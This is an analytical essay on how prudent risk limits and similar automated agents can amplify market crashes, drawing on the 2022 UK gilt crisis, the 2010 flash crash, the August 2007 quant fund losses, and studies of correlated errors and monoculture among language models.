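The case for a selling loop is clearer in the UK in September 2022, because the assets were government bonds (gilts) and the forced sellers were easier to identify. Many UK pension schemes have promised fixed pensions for decades ahead, and the cost of those promises in today's money rises when long-term interest rates fall. Gilt prices also rise when rates fall, so gains on gilts would offset the higher cost of the pensions. To get this protection, schemes invested in liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, many of which borrowed to buy more gilts than the schemes' own money could buy.

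On 23 September the government announced large tax cuts without matching savings, and gilt prices fell sharply. In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee that October, Jon Cunliffe, then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reported that the yield on 30-year gilts had risen by 0.35 percentage points on each of two separate days. Such a rise lowers the price of a 30-year bond by roughly 6%. A fund whose assets were three times its equity would lose about 18% of that equity in a day.

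The funds had to find cash for their lenders or reduce their borrowing, so they sold gilts, which lowered prices further. Cunliffe wrote that, without intervention, they might have had to sell at least £50 billion of long-dated gilts quickly, when average trading was about £12 billion a day. On 28 September the Bank announced that it would buy long-dated gilts, and by 14 October it had bought £19.3 billion. Because the Bank was a large buyer with no such limit to obey, its purchases stopped falling prices from forcing more sales.

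Higher interest rates also reduced the cost of the pensions the schemes had promised, so holding gilts was not a reckless bet, and many schemes' overall finances improved. But their lenders wanted cash within days, while the benefit of cheaper pensions would arrive over decades. A limit based only on a fund's assets, borrowing and collateral could therefore require the fund to sell even when its principal had become more secure.

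### The failures that limits prevent

These episodes do not show that markets would be safer without limits, since an agent that ignores its losses may fail, and its lenders may then sell everything it held. To compare the two dangers, suppose that in the leverage example γ = 0.05 and the agents start with a ratio of 10. They either hold their shares throughout or sell continuously in small amounts to keep the ratio at 10. The impact of each sale depends on the original holdings, so the first total fall is slightly smaller than the 1.8% above.

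| Fall caused by the news alone | No limit: total fall | No limit: equity left from $10 | Limit: total fall | Limit: equity left from $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | $9.00 | 1.7% | $8.40 |
| 5% | 5% | $5.00 | 7.5% | $4.60 |
| 10% | 15%, after lenders sell | $0 | 13.7% | $2.30 |

After a small or moderate shock, the limit makes the price fall further and leaves the agents with less money. They start to do better with the limit when the news alone would lower the price by about 6%. At 10%, they all survive with the limit but would all fail without it. If failures would spread, as in the lending networks of the previous section, the case for the limit is even stronger.

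The limit helps only if agents have time to sell. If the price drops by 10% before anyone can trade, every agent loses all its equity whether or not it has a limit. Trading halts can allow time to find buyers, but they also delay the sales that limits require.

The greatest benefit of a leverage cap may be that it restrains borrowing in the first place, which the table also leaves out. Agents that started with a ratio of 20 would fail after a 5% fall. A VaR limit restrains borrowing less reliably, because it permits more when prices have been calm. Danielsson and colleagues note that capital rules not based on measured risk, such as a plain leverage ratio, do not add to this cycle. That is true of borrowing encouraged by calm markets, but a plain leverage cap can still force agents to sell after a loss, as the first example showed.

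Limits can also correct bad incentives. Danielsson and colleagues cite a model by Adrian and Shin in which a VaR limit restrains excessive risk-taking inside a firm. They also cite a 2008 paper by Danielsson and Zigrand in which such a limit reduces free-riding, though it also lowers liquidity and makes prices move together more. Samiri (2024), in *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, finds that a VaR rule can compound banks' losses when more borrowers default, but dampens the effect in some circumstances.

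The harm is smallest when agents are well below their limits. An agent with a limit of 10 and a ratio of 5 can lose 1% on its shares without having to sell any, and may even buy from others. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, speculators choose to keep such a buffer, but only to protect themselves.

A buffer also has to be usable in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues illustrate this with the economist Charles Goodhart's story of a traveller who arrives at a station late at night and finds one taxi. The driver refuses to take him because local rules require a taxi to be at the stand at all times. UK regulators faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Life insurers normally had to show that they could survive a further 25% fall in share prices, but the regulators suspended this test for several weeks. When shares fell again in 2002, they weakened the test to avoid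 forcing insurers to sell. Such relief can stop a selling loop, but firms that expect it may take more risk beforehand.

Automated agents could strengthen both the calming and the destabilising effects. Danielsson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability*, argues that AI systems will tend to buy during small shocks, when doing so is profitable, and so limit the fall in prices. But if a firm's survival depends on selling before others do, its AI system will sell as fast as it can, and so will its rivals' systems. A crisis that once took days or weeks might then take minutes or hours. In his slides for *AI and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson (2024) adds that AI can destabilise the system "even when only doing what it is supposed to do". This argument is theoretical and is not based on measurements of how such systems trade. If it is right, the buffers matter even more, because a central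 bank that needs several days to organise purchases, as the Bank of England did in 2022, might not start buying until the selling was over.

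## What does the 2010 flash crash show?

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell sharply and recovered in about half an hour, with no news that could explain both movements. At its lowest, the Dow Jones Industrial Average was about 9% below the previous day's close. This "flash crash" is a useful test of the argument so far because computer programs did much of the trading, and most of them appear to have followed their owners' rules.

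The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees US futures markets, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Investors had been nervous all day about government debt in Europe. By 2:30 p.m. in New York the Dow was down about 2.5%, and it had become harder to sell E-mini futures. An E-mini is a contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or about $55,000 that day, and investors use it to bet on the whole market or protect themselves against a fall. Buyers' waiting orders for E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30.

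At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it already held. The regulators' staff did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Its program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Within the previous year, the company had made a sale of similar size by combining manual trading with programs that took price and time into account. That sale took more than five hours, while this one took about 20 minutes.

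High-frequency traders were among the first buyers. These firms use programs that trade many times a second and rarely hold a large position for long. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44, as the price fell roughly 3%. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold, which the staff compared to passing a hot potato. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds, and by 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

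At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, stopped trading for five seconds because orders already in the system would otherwise have moved the price by more than a set amount. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and then began to rise. The fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 during the recovery.

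Even after the index had begun to recover, some sellers of individual shares and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) found almost no buyers, and many shares fell further. ETFs, which hold a basket of assets and trade like shares, fared especially badly. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, briefly traded at one cent, down from about $40. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the exchanges later cancelled those 20,000 trades.

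### The rules that participants followed

The sale reduced the fund company's own risk. Nothing suggests that the order exceeded any limit its investors had set, and CME considered it legitimate. The problem was that the program used trading volume as a guide to how much the market could absorb. Kyle (2014) notes in the slides for his talk *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that hot-potato trading sped up the sale. The 27,000 contracts that high-frequency traders exchanged in those few seconds could by themselves have raised the program's target for the next minute by as many as 2,400 contracts, even though those traders had been willing to keep only 200.

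High-frequency firms do not publish their risk limits, but their trading records give a good idea of how much they were willing to hold. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, examined every E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 3–6 May and the accounts on both sides of each. They looked for accounts that bought and sold throughout the day but held little at any one time, and classed the 16 most active as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On 6 May, the high-frequency traders as a group never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers as a group never more than 1,500. Both figures were similar to those of the previous three days.

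This was probably sensible for each firm, since a small holding limits its losses if prices fall. But 5,500 contracts were worth only about $300 million, and the fund company was selling $4.1 billion worth. Kirilenko and colleagues connect this to a model by Huang and Wang, in which market makers find it costly to be present all the time, so they choose to hold too little to absorb a sudden large sale. The price then has to fall far enough to attract other buyers. In the model, this can happen without any market maker breaking a rule or making a mistake.

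Cross-market arbitrageurs look for the same thing at different prices in different markets. If E-minis become cheaper than the shares in the index, an arbitrageur can buy E-minis and sell the shares, or sell an ETF that tracks them. If the whole market then falls, her gains on the shares or ETF offset her losses on the E-minis, so she takes very little risk. Her purchases give the futures seller a buyer, but her sales carry the selling pressure into the share market. In the flash crash, share prices therefore fell within moments of futures prices.

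The clearest case of prudent withdrawal came from market makers in shares, firms that quote prices at which they will both buy and sell. Many had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that employees could check what was happening. The firms told CFTC and SEC staff that during the pause they worried that their price data might be wrong, that they might be close to their risk limits, that something terrible might have happened that they hadn't heard about, and that exchanges might cancel some of their trades but not others.

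That last worry made buying riskier just when the market needed buyers. Suppose a firm buys a $40 share for $15 and quickly resells it for $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, because $15 is more than 60% below the earlier price, the firm has sold a share it no longer owns. It may have to buy another for $40, turning an apparent $15 profit into a $10 loss.

After weighing such risks, some firms quoted worse prices or offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number stopped trading. Other firms that normally filled small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges, where those orders competed for the few remaining buyers. Market makers required to quote prices continuously could comply without providing the liquidity the rule was meant to secure, by posting a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Nobody expected to trade at such prices,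 but some sellers had no other bids left.

### Who paid for the withdrawal

Many of the people who lost money were small investors following their own loss limits. With a stop-loss order, an investor tells a broker to sell if the price falls to a chosen level. This caps the loss only if someone is willing to buy near that level. Suppose an investor owned a $40 share and had set her stop at $36. If the highest remaining offer to buy was $17, her share would have sold at that price, and she would have lost $23 on a share that was soon worth about $40 again. The exchanges would not have cancelled the trade, because $17 is only 57.5% below $40. They would have cancelled a sale at $15, and she would have kept her share.

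In a speech that September, Mary Schapiro, then chairman of the SEC, estimated that the fall had triggered more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders between 2:30 and 3:00. She calculated that the investors lost over $200 million if they sold at an average of 10% below that day's closing prices. The 10% was only an illustration, so the true loss could have been quite different.

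Investors in ETFs suffered disproportionately. In preliminary figures that May, the SEC (2010) found that 227 of the 326 affected securities were ETFs, although ETFs made up only about a tenth of the securities it examined. The fund company's investors also lost money because its program sold at low prices. Every 1% off the price of the first 35,000 contracts cost them roughly $19 million, though gains on the contracts as the price fell further would have offset some of that.

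People who held their shares throughout the crash lost very little because prices recovered quickly. The crash also did not cause a recession or stop businesses from borrowing. It is therefore good evidence that a market can suddenly stop serving people who depend on it, but not that such failures do lasting damage to the wider economy.

### Competing explanations

The regulators' staff gave the fund company's order a central role, which others have disputed. CME published a response the day after the report appeared. *The Microstructure of the "Flash Crash"* (Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara, 2011) puts more weight on the balance between buying and selling earlier in the day. *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets* (Menkveld and Yueshen, 2019) points to arbitrage. In 2015, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in west London, of contributing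 to the crash by placing fake orders.

| Account | Evidence | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| CFTC and SEC staff | Trading records from both markets, and interviews with firms | A large automatic sale met few buyers, and other firms then withdrew |
| Kirilenko and colleagues | Every E-mini trade over four days, by account | Selling exceeded what short-term traders were willing to hold |
| Easley and colleagues | E-mini prices and trading volumes | One-sided trading drove market makers away |
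| Menkveld and Yueshen | The large seller's trades, and prices in several markets | Arbitrage broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in one market |
| CME | The exchange's own records | General market conditions mattered more than the large order |
| The case against Sarao | His orders, cancellations and trading software | Fake sell orders helped to unbalance the market |

CME argued that the order was too small to have caused the crash. The 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume, and the fund company accounted for less than 5% of the volume sold in the three and a half minutes before the low, when the price fell fastest. It sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. If the 5% figure is right, the program fell well short of its 9% target when volume surged, so the feedback from hot-potato trading was weaker than it would have been at the target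 rate.

The broker Instinet made a similar argument in Investment Magazine's *Flash crash triggered by one big trade* (2010). It compared about 12,600 contracts sold by the fund company's program with the 140,000 that high-frequency traders exchanged between 2:41 and 2:44. This comparison is misleading because the high-frequency traders bought nearly as much as they sold, for net sales of only about 2,000 contracts. The program only sold, so even on Instinet's estimate, its net selling was about six times theirs.

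Another comparison suggests that the order mattered. Kirilenko and colleagues find that during the fall, traders who were selling to reduce their positions over the day sold 33,944 more contracts than similar buyers bought. The fund company had sold about 35,000, so without its order the two groups would have been roughly in balance, assuming everyone else had behaved the same way. But the program went on to sell another 40,000 contracts as the price rose. The order probably helped start the crash, but how far the price fell depended on how many buyers were available.

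How the program placed its orders also matters, because an order that waits for a buyer usually moves the price less than one that accepts whatever buyers are offering. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argued that all of the program's orders waited for buyers. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half were limit orders, which set a minimum price, and half were market orders, which accept whatever buyers are offering. Nanex was therefore probably wrong. Limit orders don't always wait either, because they can trade immediately if their minimum price is low enough.

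#### Did high-frequency traders behave differently?

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the crash changed how short-term traders responded to prices. They related the change in the traders' holdings each second to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. While prices were falling, this relationship hardly changed for high-frequency traders but changed significantly for the slower market makers.

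High-frequency traders therefore probably didn't panic, but behaviour that works well on an ordinary day can still make a bad day worse. They often traded just before prices moved. Over the three days before 6 May, they made about 34% of all sales that accepted an existing offer to buy, but 55% of those just before the best available price fell and only 15% of those just after. They were taking the last good offers before slower traders could reach them, and they behaved similarly on the day of the crash.

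Kirilenko and colleagues became more cautious in their conclusions over time. In a 2011 draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. In the 2014 version, they wrote that these traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the abstract of the final paper, they claim only that the traders' trading pattern did not change. This caution is justified, because holdings and prices affect each other and the study's method cannot separate cause from effect. The data also leave out orders that never led to a trade, so they can't show how quickly firms withdrew their offers.

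#### One-sided trading

Easley and colleagues start from a different danger, which is that a market maker loses money if it keeps buying from people who know the price is about to fall. It cannot see what they know, but a long run of sales is a warning. To measure how one-sided trading is, they divide it into blocks of equal volume and estimate how much of each block came from buyers and how much from sellers. A block with 80% sales and 20% purchases has an imbalance of 0.6. Their measure, VPIN, is the average imbalance over a number of recent blocks. It ranges from 0 for balanced trading to 1 for entirely one-sided trading. They found that VPIN was abnormally high in the hours before the crash, and argued that market makers responded by leaving the market.

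If so, this would be another case of prudent withdrawal. However, *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2014) found that VPIN peaked after the crash rather than before it, and that it predicted volatility mainly because it rises mechanically when trading is heavy. The idea that market makers fear better-informed traders is still reasonable, but VPIN is weak evidence that this fear caused the flash crash.

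#### Broken links between markets

According to the official account, arbitrageurs spread the fall from futures to shares, while Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that the crash got worse because arbitrage stopped. Both could be true at different times. At first, arbitrageurs bought E-minis and passed some of the selling on to the share market. If they then stopped, the fund company could sell only to traders already in the E-mini market, which would help explain why its sale was so costly.

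An article in INSEAD Knowledge explains that prices for the same shares stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were the first to crash. This timing fits the theory but does not prove it. For example, market makers might have withdrawn first, causing both the price gaps and the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their own evidence "suggestive".

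#### The case against Navinder Sarao

The authorities accused Sarao of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade. Large fake sell orders make other traders think the price will fall, so they lower their own prices and the spoofer can buy for less. According to the authorities, Sarao used a program on 6 May that kept several large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved. For more than two hours, these orders were worth about $170 million to $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders waiting in the E-mini market.

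Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. Because he pleaded guilty, no trial tested how much he had contributed to the crash. His orders may have made the market look weaker and discouraged buyers, but he was at most one contributor among several. He switched off his program at about 2:40, roughly five minutes before the low, and he had used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash.

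Sarao's case still complicates any claim that everyone on 6 May was following the rules. The regulators' staff did not mention him in 2010, and Kirilenko and colleagues could not have detected his fake orders because their data contained only completed trades. Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit". This still seems right, although Chilton did not yet know about Sarao.

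### Prudent withdrawal without a rogue trader

The strongest evidence from 6 May that prudent choices can add up to a failure comes from individual shares rather than futures. Many of the most extreme trades took place after 2:45, when the index was already recovering. The absence of market makers can explain why somebody would sell a $40 share for a cent while the market as a whole was rising, which neither the fund company's order nor Sarao's can easily do. Each market maker had good reasons to pause, and one firm's pause would have mattered little if the others had stayed.

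The firms' reasons for withdrawing come from what they told regulators, and a firm would rather call its withdrawal prudent than panicked. Nobody knows how much the firms would have lost by staying, or how many would have had to stay to prevent the worst trades. The five-second halt in futures trading suggests that briefly stopping everyone can work better than letting firms leave one by one, but the price might have started to recover then even without the halt.

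A useful comparison is the US Treasury market on 15 October 2014, when, between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m., the yield on 10-year government bonds fell by 0.16 percentage points and then rose back. Such a fall raises the bond's price by roughly 1.4%, a large move for one of the world's most heavily traded assets. Weak retail sales figures had come out an hour earlier, but no news explained why the yield fell and recovered within those twelve minutes.

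*The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a report by staff from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve Board, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the SEC and the CFTC, found no single cause. Offers to trade near the current price had already become scarcer in the hour before. During the twelve minutes, high-frequency firms kept quoting prices, but for smaller amounts. Banks that dealt in the bonds quoted less attractive prices, and for a short time they offered almost none for sale in the main electronic market between dealers.

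Both groups were limiting their own risk, and both made it harder for others to trade. The investigators identified no counterpart to the $4.1 billion order or to Sarao, so in one way the episode is clearer evidence than the flash crash that ordinary caution can destabilise a market. The price also rose, so forced selling of the kind described in the previous section cannot have caused the move. However, the bonds continued to trade and their price moved much less than those of many shares on 6 May, so caution alone may have been enough to cause a sharp swing but not a collapse.

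Neither episode shows that similar computer models made the same decisions. To preserve confidentiality, Kirilenko and colleagues published results for the 16 high-frequency accounts as a group, so readers cannot tell how closely the accounts' strategies matched. Hot-potato trading suggests that the firms disagreed from moment to moment, since they could trade with one another only if some were buying while others sold, but they were all unwilling to hold many contracts for long. The market makers in shares had similar pause rules, but firms can arrive at similar rules without using the same model. To find out whether agents that share a model make the same choices, researchers need to see what each agent decides in the same situation.

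## Do agents built on similar models act alike?

Agents may act alike because they follow the same strategy, learn from the same data, run on the same underlying model, or react to one another. Each cause calls for a different remedy. Giving the 1,000 trading agents 1,000 different models would do little good if every model had learned the same lesson from the same price history. If the agents were all copies of one model, hiding their trades from one another wouldn't help much either.

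### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, some of the most successful US hedge funds reported record losses. According to press reports at the time, one Highbridge fund had lost 18% for the month by 8 August, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. The funds that lost the most were "market-neutral". They used computer models to choose shares to buy and shares to sell short (borrow and sell, in the hope of buying them back for less). Because such a fund sells short about as much as it buys, a general rise or fall in share prices should hardly affect it.

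Hedge funds keep their trades secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, in proportion to how far each was from the average. If shares rose by 1% on average, for example, it would buy three times as much of a share that fell by 2% as of one that didn't move. The strategy profits when prices reverse and loses when they keep moving the same way, as they tend to do while somebody is selling off a large portfolio.

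| | Simulated strategy | With 8:1 leverage | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.2% | −4.6% | +0.6% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.8% | −11.3% | +1.4% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.9% | −11.4% | −3.0% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.9% | +23.7% | 0.0% |

The leveraged column is probably closer to what real funds experienced. As more competitors adopted the strategy, its average daily return fell from 0.57% in 1998 to 0.15% in 2006. By then a fund needed positions worth about eight times its capital to earn what positions worth twice its capital had once earned.

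Khandani and Lo think that one or more large market-neutral portfolios were sold quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage-related investments. The sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Many of those funds then cut their own positions, either by choice or because they had breached limits set by their lenders, causing further losses. Khandani and Lo call this response "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". In the simulation, a leveraged fund that kept its positions all week lost about 5.5%, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening lost about 24%.

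All four reasons for similar action could have contributed. The funds looked for profitable patterns in the same historical data, and many of them bought their risk models from the same few suppliers. They also reacted to price changes caused by other funds' sales. But overlapping holdings could have been enough on their own. Khandani and Lo illustrate this with a strategy that buys shares with odd identification numbers and sells short those with even ones. If several large funds followed it and one had to liquidate quickly, the others would lose money, even though the strategy isn't based on any view of the shares that could be right or wrong.

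Similar strategies were not enough either. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of distress in August 1998, when Russia's default ruined several funds that traded bonds. Khandani and Lo suggest that in 1998 fewer firms held both bonds and market-neutral share portfolios, less money was invested in such share strategies, and the funds borrowed less.

This reconstruction is plausible but indirect, because Khandani and Lo had no access to any fund's records. The simulation covers one strategy, uses only US shares and ignores trading costs. The best evidence for a forced sale is Friday's rebound, since bad news about the companies would probably have lowered prices for longer. In a follow-up, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades to date the main sell-off to the morning of Monday 6 August, after a shorter one on 1 August. They also found signs that market makers withdrew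 from the market starting on 8 August, so similar funds may not have caused all of the damage.

### How a better model can lead to worse decisions

Researchers can test whether AI agents act alike by putting the same question to many models and comparing the answers. They are concerned about model monoculture, in which many agents depend on the same or closely similar models. In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved that if several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions can become worse overall, even when the algorithm is more accurate than the method each used before.

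In the model, employers choose from the same candidates. In a simplified version, two employers take turns to hire, in random order. One candidate is worth $100,000 to whoever hires her, and the others are worth nothing. An employer's own interviewer overlooks her 40% of the time and so ranks her last. A hiring algorithm overlooks her only 20% of the time, but it gives both employers the same ranking if they both use it. The table shows one employer's average gain.

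| | The other employer uses an interviewer | The other employer uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **She uses an interviewer** | $42,000 | $36,000 |
| **She uses the algorithm** | $56,000 | $40,000 |

Each employer gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They gain $40,000 each, but would have gained $42,000 each if both had kept their interviewers. Two interviewers who err independently both miss the best candidate only 16% of the time, whereas the shared algorithm misses her 20% of the time. If the algorithm's error rate were below 16%, both employers would be better off sharing it. A shared model's accuracy can therefore outweigh the disadvantage of monoculture if it is high enough.

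The cost is smaller if different models make different mistakes. Whether they do is something researchers can measure.

### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. One had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The other leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most of them with nine wrong answers. There the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected at random.

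Buying models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share more of those that remain.

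Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews, whereas identical rankings would leave out 75%. When each firm picked one of the available language models at random, about 20% got no interviews. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so shared error doesn't explain all of the 20%. Kim and colleagues also cite Peng and Garg's argument that monoculture can help applicants on average, because firms still hire about as many people and applicants with several offers can choose among them.

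A common safeguard is to ask several models and follow the majority. In a test of 15 models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors explain only part of this gap, because a majority vote also gives weaker models' answers the same weight as the best model's. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a user would not have known which one to believe.

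#### Shared models or hard questions?

High agreement doesn't by itself show that the models have anything in common. Suppose two unrelated models always answer easy questions correctly and get 60% of hard ones wrong, and half the questions are hard. Each model is wrong on 30% of all questions. Both are wrong on 18%, twice the 9% expected if their errors were statistically independent, because all their errors fall on the hard questions. The correlation between their errors is about 0.43.

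In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues used. Once they accounted for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. This criticism is especially credible because Garg worked on the earlier study and Raghavan on the original theory of monoculture.

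The adjustment can also hide a real monoculture. If every model in a sample shares a blind spot, the questions in that blind spot will look hard, and researchers will attribute the shared errors to the questions' difficulty. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models' errors seemed unrelated. The similarity became visible as they added models from other companies, which could answer some of the "hard" questions. Jo and colleagues conclude that any measure of monoculture depends on which models a researcher compares and what she means by independence.

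Even unrelated models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the agreement between each pair of models with how strongly the wrong answers to the same question attracted all the other models.

If 1,000 agents misjudge the same event, the damage to third parties doesn't depend on the cause, but the remedy does. Using a wider variety of models can correct a blind spot that the agents share, but it can't make an event easy to judge if it was hard for anyone.

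*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports how GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro takes as evidence that the three work almost like a single forecaster. But this correlation is weak evidence that the models reason alike, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If two people answered every question by tossing separate coins to choose between 20% and 80%, and half the events happened, their errors would still have a correlation of about 0.74.

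### Simulated traders and the effect of training

Comparing copies of one model with a group of different models on the same questions can show how much more alike agents act when they share a model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) describes a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Each copy started with $100. The copies took turns trading. On its turn, each copy saw the current price and bought an answer only if its confidence in that answer exceeded the price.

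The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70. By the formula for the variance of an average loss, given earlier for the 1,000 trading accounts, averaging ten agents with that correlation reduces the error only as much as averaging 1.4 independent agents would. With 1,000 agents, the figure is still about 1.4. In the experiment, the market's answers were right about as often with 40 copies as with five, and no more often than those of one copy working alone.

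Most of this similarity did not come from the agents observing one another. Copies of Llama that answered separately already had a correlation of 0.59. Across four families of small models, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. The difficulty of the questions could explain much of the correlation between different models, particularly because the questions were chosen to expose common misconceptions. It does not so easily explain why copies of the same model were more alike, since all the models answered the same questions.

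Begin and colleagues trace part of the similarity to preference optimisation, a training stage that teaches a model to favour the kind of answer that people, or another model, preferred. They compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this stage. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one about nine times larger.

Joint failures can become less common even when correlation rises, because the training can also make errors rarer. Correlation rose in both models. In the larger model, accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. The changes in correlation and accuracy together imply that the chance of two copies both being wrong fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%. In the smaller model, accuracy hardly improved, and that chance rose from about 25% to 29%.

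#### A shared shift towards caution

Shared errors are a problem for agents that must judge facts. Trading agents must also decide how much risk to take, which training may influence too. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, gave 50 language models five standard tests of attitude to risk and repeated each test 100 times. One test let a model bet any part of $10, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. Some models bet everything and others nothing. Most had a similar attitude to risk across tests, but even models from the same family could differ sharply.

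Ouyang and colleagues then gave five models further training to be harmless, helpful and honest. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed cautious even when told to be more willing to take risks. The caution also affected forecasts. After heavy training of this kind, models that read transcripts of companies' calls with investors underestimated how much the companies would invest.

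This is evidence that similar training pushes different models in the same direction, but a risk-seeking model and a risk-averse one can both become more cautious and still make opposite choices. It also doesn't show that the training would make markets less stable. More cautious agents might sell earlier in a crisis, but they might also borrow less beforehand and so have less need to sell. The tests could not settle this because the models made each choice in isolation, with no earlier losses and no other traders. A model update may be a more immediate danger. If an AI company changes its model's attitude to risk, every agent that runs on the model could change its behaviour on the same day, even though no principal's risk tolerance has changed.

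### When agents react to one another

Agents that share no model can still act alike if they learn from one another's actions. Suppose each agent receives a private hint about whether a share is worth buying, and each hint is right 70% of the time. The first two agents follow their hints and both buy. A third agent whose own hint is to sell should still buy if the price hasn't changed, because two hints in favour outweigh one against. Later agents face the same evidence and also buy, so their actions add no new information. The first two hints are both wrong 9% of the time, and then everyone who follows them is wrong too.

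Rising prices weaken this argument. If each purchase raises the price enough to reflect what it reveals about the buyer's hint, the third agent pays for the information in the first two purchases and gains nothing by copying them. She should rely on her own hint instead. But human subjects in laboratory markets often follow the crowd or don't trade at all.

Language models may herd less than people do. In *Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), a Federal Reserve study, Hansen and Lee repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models made more rational decisions than the human subjects and relied mainly on their private information rather than on the market trend. If this carried over to real markets, AI advice could lead to fewer price bubbles. But the researchers could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in settings where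 herding was the best choice. So the study is good evidence that AI agents don't simply copy one another, but it doesn't rule out herding by agents that have a good reason to follow others. Agents that rely on private information can also still act alike if they all read the same news and interpret it with the same model.

#### The social multiplier

Nagaraj and Lee describe how such reactions add up. Suppose that each agent would do an average of 1 unit of harm if it didn't react to the others, and that it adds λ units for every unit the average agent does. If x is the average harm, then x = 1 + λx, so x = 1/(1 − λ). The factor 1/(1 − λ) is the social multiplier. When λ = 0.5, the reactions double the harm, and when λ = 0.9, they increase it tenfold. The equation is the same as for the selling loop, with λ in place of the loop gain, so the harm has no stable level if λ reaches 1.

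A constant multiplier increases the average harm, but independent risks still average out across a large population. If λ is always 0.2 and the agents' own shocks are independent, the average harm settles close to 1.25 units as the number of agents grows, which is higher than it would be without the reactions but just as predictable.

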